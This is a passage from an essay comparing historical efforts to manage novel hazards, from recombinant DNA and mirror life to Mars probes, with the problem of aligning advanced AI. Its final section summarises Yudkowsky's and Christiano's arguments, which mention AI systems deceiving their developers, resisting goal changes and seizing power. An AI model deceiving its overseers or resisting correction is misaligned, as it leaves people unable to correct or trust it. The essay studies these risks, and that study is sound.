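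The best-known breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco, where a team was racing to clone the rat insulin gene. From January to March 1977 a junior researcher, Axel Ullrich, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the team learned of the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

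The mistake probably endangered nobody, since the plasmid had already passed its main review. But the team knew it was breaking the rules and kept going because it was in a race, which was a bad sign for a system that relied on honesty.

### Matched containment

The 1976 guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s.

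| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work in airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, and further barriers around them |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with laboratory data showing that it rarely survives outside |
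| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness had also been confirmed in animals |

A stricter level on one scale could partly make up for a looser level on the other. For example, researchers could clone random pieces of primate DNA in either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. The guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, developed the best-known weakened strain, chi-1776. It could grow only if researchers supplied nutrients that are scarce in nature, and bile in the gut would damage it. A strain qualified for EK2 only if fewer than one in 100 million of its bacteria could perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

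This sounds extremely safe, but bacteria are numerous. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² of them, so if someone poured it down a drain, as many as

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

might survive. Physical barriers reduce the number that get out in the first place. Suppose that a laboratory lets one bacterium in 10,000 escape. If the two barriers fail independently, the share that both escape and survive is

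10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹²

or about one bacterium from the whole litre. Either barrier alone would be much less effective.

As with the safety devices in nuclear weapons, the weak step is the assumption of independence. Hardy bacteria might contaminate a culture of the weakened strain and pick up its plasmids. Suppose this happens in one culture in 1,000, and that one in 100 of the hardy bacteria survives outside. The average survival rate is then at least

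10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

which is 1,000 times the permitted limit, however feeble chi-1776 itself may be. People can also defeat both barriers at once, since a careless team may neglect its cabinets as well as the purity of its strain. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be less crippled than their designers had believed.

### The tests that justified relaxation

Relaxing the rules required evidence on whether foreign DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ and whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal with that virus.

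At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on infectious disease agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. To start an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, attach itself there, resist the body's defences and spread to other people. K-12 was poor at these things after decades in laboratories, and one added gene was very unlikely to provide all these abilities. Some of this evidence was already available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

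Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led an experiment to answer the second question. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters and infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount of working virus would be detectable. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not become infected with the virus.

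To interpret that result, the researchers also needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the intact virus. Injecting between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was still enough to infect them. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times as much, stayed healthy. So even if bacteria broke open in the gut and released viral DNA, it was unlikely to cause infection.

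The historian Susan Wright has accused the scientists of designing the risk tests to reassure the public. Grist quotes from the transcript of a planning meeting at which one scientist called the issue "molecular politics, not molecular biology" and another conceded that using known disease germs would make more scientific sense. Grist also says that some test animals developed tumours. This does not necessarily contradict the mouse results, because viral DNA can cause a tumour without producing new virus. The complaint about the design is more serious, because a test with weakened bacteria showed that work under the existing rules was fairly safe but was less informative about the hardier bacteria that later rules might allow.

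Meanwhile the record of ordinary research was growing. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a new draft letter, never published, that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. By the rule of three, 250 clean studies give an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the chance of harm per study. That is not very reassuring, and few laboratories were looking for effects that take years to appear, such as cancers. The biological arguments about K-12 were a stronger justification for relaxation than this record. By 1983 the record was much stronger, with millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories and no demonstrated hazard.

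Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. Most natural animal genes would therefore not work in bacteria, so bacteria were less likely to produce a harmful animal protein by accident.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially on 22 December 1978, when it lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations says the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Talbot, an NIH official writing in 1983, says they were still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

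### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often fought the university, warned of incurable diseases and monsters. After a crowded hearing that ran until one in the morning, the city council halted the riskier experiments, those needing P3 or P4 containment, while a review board of local residents studied the question.

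The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They listened to more than 75 hours of testimony, visited laboratories and held a debate between scientists. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions, and the council enacted their recommendations in February.

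Many scientists had dreaded this kind of public involvement, but the residents reached almost the same conclusion as the experts. The work stopped for about six months, slightly less than during the scientists' own moratorium. Unlike the people at Asilomar, the board's members had the advantage of having no experiments waiting.

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978, including one with fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences. None became law. Berg, who had been among the first to publicise the danger, spent much of this period opposing legislation.

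### Prudence, overreaction or self-interest

Berg defended the moratorium by arguing that scientists did not know enough to rule out a disaster. In 1977, worn down by the political fight, he would not say on television whether he would do it again, but he later became proud of Asilomar. Fredrickson argues that any judgement should leave out the later safety record, which nobody could have known in 1975.

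Watson thought the hazard had been overestimated from the start and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that new combinations of genes would usually make bacteria less able to compete in nature, so the bacteria would die out. Events have largely supported these critics, though Grace finds no agreement on whether scientists should have known at the time that the hazard was overestimated.

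The case for the original pause is strong. It delayed research by about seven months, when researchers with little training in microbiology were about to try many new combinations of DNA at once. The later restrictions are harder to defend, because eighteen months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the first major relaxation, while some researchers waited for scarce P4 laboratories or took their work abroad. Safety rules are easier to justify if the people who write them also decide what evidence would be enough to loosen them.

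The hazard was also real in some cases. The finding of safety applies to accidents in the kinds of experiment that people actually did, mostly with *E. coli* K-12, and not to experiments that the guidelines prohibited or to someone deliberately making a more dangerous germ.

The good outcome also doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a real threat. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. Grace is also unsure whether the scientists would have stopped for good if the risks had looked worse, because many of them strongly wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation.

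A third group of critics objects to how the scientists defined the problem. The organisers excluded the genetic engineering of people and military uses from the 1975 meeting. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says that they expected biological warfare to provoke alarm and justified leaving it out by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. But the convention did not stop the Soviet Union, which had signed it and sent scientists to Asilomar, from secretly expanding an enormous biological weapons programme.

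Commercial interests also received little attention. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had publicly supported. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and that this idea has bred distrust over time. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes the first NIH guidelines as evidence that self-regulation can succeed. The two views are partly compatible. Scientists were well placed to notice the hazard early and to design weakened bacteria, but they also chose which hazards to discuss, and they left out biological weapons, which governments were working on. The NIH partly accepted the criticism. From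 1978, at least six of the 25 members of its committee had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health, and every local safety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

### Grace's comparison with preparations for AI

Grace studied Asilomar to see whether people had ever successfully handled a problem like the risks from advanced AI. She compared the two cases on six features that seem to make AI hard to prepare for.

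| Feature of preparing for AI | Did recombinant DNA share it? |
|---|---|
| The danger is new | Partly. The organisms were new, but disease was familiar |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | No. Future Nobel laureates led the effort |
| The prediction depends on complex arguments | Yes |
| The precautions are useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| There is little chance to learn from feedback | Yes |
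| People act at least 15 years ahead | No. The experiments were ready to begin |

The last row shows the largest difference. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The row on scientific concern describes the situation in 2015, when AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk.

Asilomar is therefore some evidence that experts can agree on precautions against a new and speculative danger. It is weak evidence that they can prepare many years ahead, and no evidence that their precautions would stop a real catastrophe. The feedback row also needs a qualification, because biologists did find a safe way to learn, which was to test a weakened bacterium in a few caged mice before allowing riskier work.

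### Mirror life, a hazard that nobody has built

In February 2025, scientists and scholars from other fields returned to Asilomar for a 50th-anniversary summit. The organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, which the 1975 meeting had left out. Participants also discussed mirror life, and the concerns about it may be the closest modern counterpart to the fears of 1974.

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same form of DNA and build their proteins from the same form of amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, explain that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror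 life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that antibiotics might fail and that the viruses that normally infect bacteria might not recognise it. If so, it could spread through the environment with little to stop it.

A letter in Science raised the danger of mirror organisms in 1992. According to Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, its author urged would-be makers of these organisms to consider such matters "in detail before getting started". Little happened until December 2024, when 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells, published a much more detailed warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that they want a moratorium on creating mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe.

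This intervention comes much earlier in the technology's development than the one in 1974. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. A pause should also require less sacrifice. Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, whereas chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without building a living cell.

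Deciding which earlier steps to restrict is harder. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and other teams are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that success in both fields could enable many more people to make a mirror cell. The National Academies have held a workshop on how to govern the milestones toward one. Any restriction on these steps will hinder some research that is harmless in itself.

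The kind of experiment that ended the recombinant DNA controversy may not be an option for mirror bacteria. Rowe and Martin could put a known virus into a weakened bacterium and see whether mice fell ill. Researchers can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, but the decisive test would require a living mirror bacterium, which they want to avoid creating. A moratorium that lasts until someone demonstrates safety could therefore last indefinitely. Supporters would accept that, because they see little benefit in a mirror bacterium that would justify the risk.

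The current discussion is also broader than the one in 1975. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists meetings on mirror life with immunologists and national ethics councils, and plans for others with African science academies. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes an October 2025 workshop that considered public engagement and the lessons of earlier controversies.

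So far the main safeguard against mirror life is agreement among scientists, which would not bind a hostile government or a determined individual. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American officials to start on laws and treaties now, because these take years, and to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection would help only after somebody had made it.

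## What the cases share and where they differ

Three of the six efforts certainly faced the hazard their participants feared. A reactor can run out of control, a nuclear weapon could have exploded in a crash, and smallpox could have returned after vaccination stopped. In the other three, the danger was absent, unproven or much smaller than people thought. The table lists the atomic test separately from the colliders, and the Mars landers separately from the Apollo quarantine, because their circumstances differed.

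| Case | Hazard real? | Trusted theory? | Approached in steps? | Could work pause? | Who could say no | Competition | Near misses | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | Yes | Yes, backed by measurements | Yes | Yes, at any step | In practice, Compton | Strong | None known | Good practice and a wide margin |
| Trinity test | No | Mostly | No | Yes, but the war discouraged it | Project leaders | Strong | None | No hazard |
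| Particle colliders | Almost certainly not | Partly | Partly, as energies rose | Yes | Laboratories and funders | Weak | None | No hazard |
| Nuclear weapon safety | Yes | Partly | Only in tests | Partly, by taking weapons off alert | The president and the military | Strong | Many | Good practice, with much more luck after 1957 |
| Mars landers | Unknown | No | No | Yes | NASA, following COSPAR's rules | Moderate | None detected | Probably a wide margin |
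| Apollo quarantine | No | No | No | Hardly, given the deadline | NASA and the Public Health Service | Strong | Repeated leaks | No hazard |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes, corrected in the field | Yes, country by country | Yes, until vaccination ended | Each government | Weak | Birmingham, 1978 | Good practice, a favourable disease and some luck |
| Recombinant DNA | Not in the experiments done | Not at first | Yes | Yes, and it did | Scientists, the NIH and local councils | Moderate | None known | Mostly no hazard |

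Skill made the clearest difference where people could find their mistakes early. Fermi's team could stop after any reading, weapon designers could test one-point safety with tiny amounts of nuclear material, and smallpox teams could go back to a village they had missed. The table has no case where skill explains success in a single all-or-nothing attempt with a real hazard and a weak theory. The sealed weapons of the late 1950s come closest, and they have the worst record of near misses.

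In cases where the hazard was absent, the good outcome is little evidence that the precautions worked. The sociologist Barry Turner wrote that even successful strategies depend on "the munificence of the environment" and on fortune (quoted in *Barry Turner*, an article about his work).

Projects under strong competition usually had weak outside control. In Chicago, at Trinity and during Apollo, the people best placed to stop the work were the ones trying to finish it. The Public Health Service could have kept the astronauts out of the country. It used that power to get a quarantine built, but not to delay the flight until the quarantine worked.

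### Failures by equally careful people

Most of the six cases are successes, so we cannot tell from them alone which precautions mattered. If failed projects took the same precautions, those precautions cannot explain the successes. A fairer test compares each success with a failure by people of similar skill who took similar care.

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine is a good comparison for Fermi's reactor. Salk made it by soaking poliovirus in formaldehyde until none of it could infect anyone. He measured the remaining live virus at intervals and found that the logarithm of the amount fell in a straight line. No test could detect the last traces, so he extended the line to work out how much longer the virus needed to soak. A 1954 trial involving about 1.8 million children found the vaccine safe and effective. The US government licensed it on 12 April 1955, hours after the results came out.

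Within two weeks, children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California were becoming paralysed. Formaldehyde had not inactivated the virus at the steady rate Salk expected, because clumps of virus and cell debris in Cutter's vaccine shielded some of the virus. By the usual estimates, about 120,000 children received vaccine containing live virus. Around 40,000 people became mildly ill, some 200 were paralysed and ten died, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys months earlier, but her warning did not reach the committee that recommended the licence.

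Salk and Fermi both drew straight lines through careful measurements. Fermi kept taking readings up to the critical point, so he would have seen his line bend before anyone could be hurt. Salk extended his line beyond the range anyone could measure. When Cutter's vaccine failed, the government withdrew it, briefly suspended the whole programme, and restarted it with better filtration and more sensitive tests. The failure was terrible for the families involved, but the country could learn from it and try again.

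The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, also passed a misleading test. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* links the break-ups to a design innovation. Engineers had pressurised a test section of the cabin more than 15,000 times before it failed, but the two aircraft broke up after only about 1,300 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier overloaded the same section to check its strength, which probably made the metal around the windows more resistant to cracks than in a new aircraft.

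Some of the most closely matched successes and failures involved the same people or institutions. Slotin was present for Fermi's successful reactor experiment in Chicago and later died from an experiment at Los Alamos. Los Alamos ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but later underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo by a factor of three. WHO eradicated smallpox after failing to eradicate malaria, on which it had spent far more.

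The failures in these comparisons involved plenty of care and expertise, which makes both look less decisive. The pairs differ more in whether people could see an error before it did harm, and in how much room they then had to respond. Because whoever chooses such pairs can be selective, the pairs are more useful for weakening claims about a practice than for proving them.

### Seven practices, tested against successes and failures

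**Pessimistic assumptions** helped Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They assumed that every collision caused fusion, so they did not need to know how readily nitrogen fuses. The same approach would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, who left out a reaction altogether. People can also disagree about which assumption is cautious. Ord describes a 1939 argument between Fermi and Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume one would happen and take precautions.

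Extreme pessimism can be unworkable. The Delaney Clause, an American law, bans any food additive that causes cancer, however weakly. Morone and Woodhouse note that regulators rarely applied it, and that better instruments were finding traces of something suspect in virtually all food.

**Measured steps** worked in Chicago because each step was small compared with the safety margin. At Los Alamos, one dropped brick could use up the whole margin. Salk's measurements stopped before the dangerous range began. Measured steps are therefore useful only if they are small compared with the margin and the instruments still work close to the danger.

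**Independent physical barriers** are less useful when the failure of one can cause another to fail. The booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986, had two rubber O-rings at each joint, so that one could hold if the other failed. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the first ring's failure led to the second's. Leveson and her colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. The early nuclear bombs support this view, since keeping the core out of the bomb gave better protection than any later arrangement of switches.

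**Numerical targets** can improve a design even when nobody can verify them. Walske's limit of one in a million did so, because Sandia's engineers could not show that existing weapons met it and invented a new approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had less success with a safety goal it proposed in 1982. Under the goal, a neighbour's risk of being killed in a reactor accident could be no more than 0.1% of the risk of being killed in any accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so for a plant with 200 people living within a mile, the limit was

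200 × 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or one expected death in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, the industry would need 30,000 years of reactor operation without such a death to confirm this, which would take 100 reactors three centuries. Engineers can instead add up the estimated chances of each sequence of pump failures, power cuts and other faults, but the total omits any sequence nobody thought of. Morone and Woodhouse found that the goal had no effect on the disputes it was supposed to settle.

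Downer (2016) describes this as a general problem in *The Aviation Paradox*, because it may be impossible to calculate extremely high reliability in advance. Measurement had little to do with one in a million becoming a popular risk limit. Econlib traces the figure to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero.

The Second World War provided something close to a natural experiment in **outside checking**. According to Ord, British and German physicists both made mistakes when they measured how well graphite slows neutrons, and both wrongly rejected it for reactors. The Americans corrected the British, but nobody corrected the Germans, who went on relying on heavy water from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A good checker also needs enough power to hold up the work. During Apollo, outside scientists found serious flaws in the quarantine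 but could not delay the launch. The commissions that certified the end of smallpox had more influence, because WHO would not declare a country free of the disease without them.

**Pausing** worked for recombinant DNA, where a few respected scientists led a small field that depended on public money. According to AI Impacts, Berg conceded in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks. An earlier attempt to withhold nuclear research failed. In March 1939 Szilard and Teller outvoted Fermi, who wanted to publish research on the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi accepted the result, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway. A week after the team's second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission.

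The most optimistic participant can break a pause that needs everyone's agreement. This has happened with messages to possible alien civilisations. Since about 2006, critics have asked for a wider discussion before anyone sends more, but no organisation has the authority to stop the senders, and at least one group transmitted in 2017. Pauses can also make a technology less safe for a while. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 stopped the full tests that Los Alamos needed to fix weapons that might not be one-point safe.

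**Starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence came in** worked for recombinant DNA, though slowly, and for spacecraft going to Mars. With the polio vaccine, the government relaxed the rules without the right evidence. For the 1954 trial, three laboratories tested each batch, and manufacturers had to produce a run of consecutive batches without live virus. When the government licensed the vaccine, it dropped the requirement for consecutive batches and relied mostly on the manufacturers' own test records. It knew that vaccine made under the strict rules was safe, but not that several companies could make safe vaccine in large quantities under looser ones.

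### The strategy that Morone and Woodhouse found

Morone and Woodhouse combined several of these practices into one sequence. They studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. In their ideal system, regulators first protect against the worst harm they can foresee, with stricter rules than they expect to need. They then reduce their uncertainty through tests and close monitoring, beginning with the most important risks because they cannot study everything. As they learn more, they tighten or loosen the rules.

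The purpose is to keep trial and error but make it workable. If an error would do too much harm, regulators should first find a way to limit the harm. If results take too long, they can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

None of the five cases followed the whole sequence. Recombinant DNA came closest, but the two scholars acknowledged that it was also the easiest case, because biologists could contain the bacteria and test the worst cases in a laboratory. Nuclear power was harder. Early designers relied on a building strong enough to contain the worst accident they considered credible. By the late 1960s, reactors had become too large for anyone to guarantee containment, so designers had to concentrate on preventing a meltdown, which meant foreseeing every way one might begin.

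The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks* found Morone and Woodhouse's book helpful but of "fairly limited scope and depth". Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, reviewed it in light of Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger, all of which fell outside the book's subject, American civilian risks to the public and the environment. The book's treatment of the greenhouse effect has aged worst, because Morone and Woodhouse expected no actual harm from it for at least half a century and the harm came sooner. They did warn that policy might not be cautious enough, and doubted that governments could avert a global risk so closely tied to people's way of life. Their strategy works only if somebody has both the authority and the will to impose the first protections.

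### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any strategy could make certain technologies safe. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after Three Mile Island. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him on that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In his theory, the most dangerous systems are both complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, even if rare, and that adding safety devices may not help because each one makes the system more complex.

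Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations looked for small signs of trouble, distrusted simple explanations, watched daily operations closely, prepared to recover from failures and deferred to whoever had the most expertise. The later smallpox campaign, with its rewards for reporting cases and its monthly reviews, fits this description well.

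Leveson and her colleagues argue that both sides misclassified the systems they studied. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no weapons accident has caused a nuclear explosion and airliners rarely crash. Air traffic control, which the other side used as a counterexample, is not tightly coupled, because it divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The close calls with nuclear weapons that Scott Sagan collected can support either theory, since they show that disasters came close and that the defences held.

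Engineers can often choose how tightly coupled a system will be. Fermi's pile and the Los Alamos assemblies used the same basic physics, but the pile's operators had minutes to respond, while those working with the assemblies had no time. Anyone designing a project that must not fail can try to build in that kind of delay.

High-reliability research offers less help with a first critical try. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, every organisation in the original project took many years to reach the performance the researchers observed. In 1926 the United States passed a law on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, but by the mid-1930s people increasingly saw that air travel still had to become safer. These organisations are good models for running a dangerous technology, but they had the chance to learn from earlier accidents.

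### Anticipation, resilience and the Collingridge dilemma

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people put too much faith in anticipation, his term for preventing harm before it happens. His *Searching for Safety* argues that resilience, the ability to recover from errors and learn from them, is usually better, because nobody can predict most dangers and because taking risks is how people discover safer ways to live. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), a letter he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, still defended his earlier claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

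WHO's record supports Wildavsky, since its smallpox programme could change course and its rigid malaria programme could not. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, made an exception for the kind of failure that matters most here. They accepted that when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

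The disagreement is then about which failures are beyond recovery, and people have often judged this badly. The biologists of the 1970s overestimated the danger and lost time and money, a loss they could bear. Underestimating the danger is worse, because people may discover the mistake too late to correct it. This favours anticipation when a permanent disaster is plausible, but not for every imaginable risk.

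Timing makes harms harder to anticipate. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, people and institutions depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Sealed nuclear weapons followed this pattern. The United States deployed thousands of them before engineers understood how they would behave in a fire, and replacing or refitting them took decades.

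Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that people can correct later. He recommended keeping several options open, making systems tolerant of error and preferring many small units to a few large ones. This advice suits power stations better than atomic bombs or viruses, because a single bomb or virus can do the damage.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the dilemma milder when the danger comes from research itself. Little was known about recombinant DNA and colliders, but control was strong because researchers formed small communities and public agencies could withhold money. The article acknowledges that these successes may have been luck and the risk assessments may have been little more than ritual. It predicts much more difficulty with technologies that are diffuse, fast-changing and hard to define, including artificial intelligence.

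## Whether advanced AI is a problem of this kind

In the historical cases, skill helped most when people could find their mistakes before those mistakes did serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether the developers of advanced AI will have that chance. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to overpower humanity must be safe the first time, and that nobody can fully test it beforehand. Some of his critics accept this but expect to learn enough from weaker systems. Others doubt that any AI will gain so much power.

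### The argument from 2022 to 2026

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI, which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky set out his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a long list that MIRI also put on its website. Most of the reasons concern alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, or at least goals that leave people alive.

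Developers normally align a model by trial and error, letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it. They cannot do this with an AI that is already able to kill everyone, because no one would survive the first bad result to correct it. So they must train and test systems too weak to be a threat, then rely on the results holding for a stronger system with options that the weaker ones never had. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in conditions a distributional shift.

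Some problems may also appear only late in a technology's development. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no steam pump had ever needed, and he reportedly drove it into a wall. Yudkowsky's main example for AI is a model that behaves well to deceive its developers, which it can do only once it is capable enough. His rough guess is that this problem would arise after about half of the others, so the rest would first appear in models that might already be deceiving their developers. Developers could try to provoke the late problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in a weaker model, and find solutions that still worked in a stronger one.

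Yudkowsky thinks alignment is hard because developers cannot retry after a failure and must finish before less careful competitors catch up. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. He would accept a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not demanding perfection.

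In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into "Before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After", when it could. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a co-worker named Bob would make a safe dictator. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

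Developers could instead trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only an AI that was easy to fool. They compare this to relying on Newton's physics for a journey near the speed of light. Newton's theory had passed an enormous number of tests, and the main hints that it would fail were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

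The opening section took the examples of Viking 1 and Mars Observer from Yudkowsky's 2026 post on irretrievability. The post adds little to the argument. He wrote it because he thought critics kept answering a claim he had not made, that people can learn nothing from weaker AI.

### What the two lost spacecraft show

Viking 1 was one of two landers that together cost $1 billion, or about $7 billion in 2025 money. A 1982 update was meant to make its battery discharge to a minimum voltage instead of for a fixed time, but it overwrote the lander's antenna software. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but failed. Yudkowsky concludes that having a way to correct errors does not remove the underlying danger, because an error can occur in the correction system itself. An AI that resisted changes to its own goals would likewise have disabled its correction system.

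Mars Observer cost $813 million and took eight years to prepare, from its approval in 1984 to its launch. NASA lost contact with it in August 1993, after 330 days in space, even though the agency had flown earlier probes, could test the spacecraft on the ground and knew the physics and chemistry involved. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers have less of all these advantages, since they understand a model's internal workings far less well than NASA understood fuel valves.

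Mars Observer is a better example than Viking, because the people who made Viking's fatal mistake were on Earth with the software in front of them. A reader of the post suggested that testing the update on a replica should have caught the mistake. Yudkowsky also selected both examples, and both are failures. Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on alignment, complains in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews who came home.

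Yudkowsky's explanation for the successes is that careful engineers succeed mainly by choosing problems they already understand. A nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor in which plain water is the only material that absorbs neutrons, because water also slows neutrons and turns to steam as the reactor heats up. An aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that stops ageing would say that NASA's methods could not help. Those methods turn a design that ought to work into one that does, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for superintelligence either.

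The historical cases mostly support him. Fermi's team in Chicago had a theory it trusted. The smallpox campaigners didn't, but they could fail for years and keep trying until they found out what worked.

### What developers can learn from weaker AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. He also thinks developers don't need to make a sudden leap from weak to strong AI, because they can keep training a model as it becomes more capable. And he expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

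Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see the problems it hides and work on them. If they fail to solve it, he argues, people will already be dead before the hidden problems can matter. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky's point about problems that appear late matters less than it seems.

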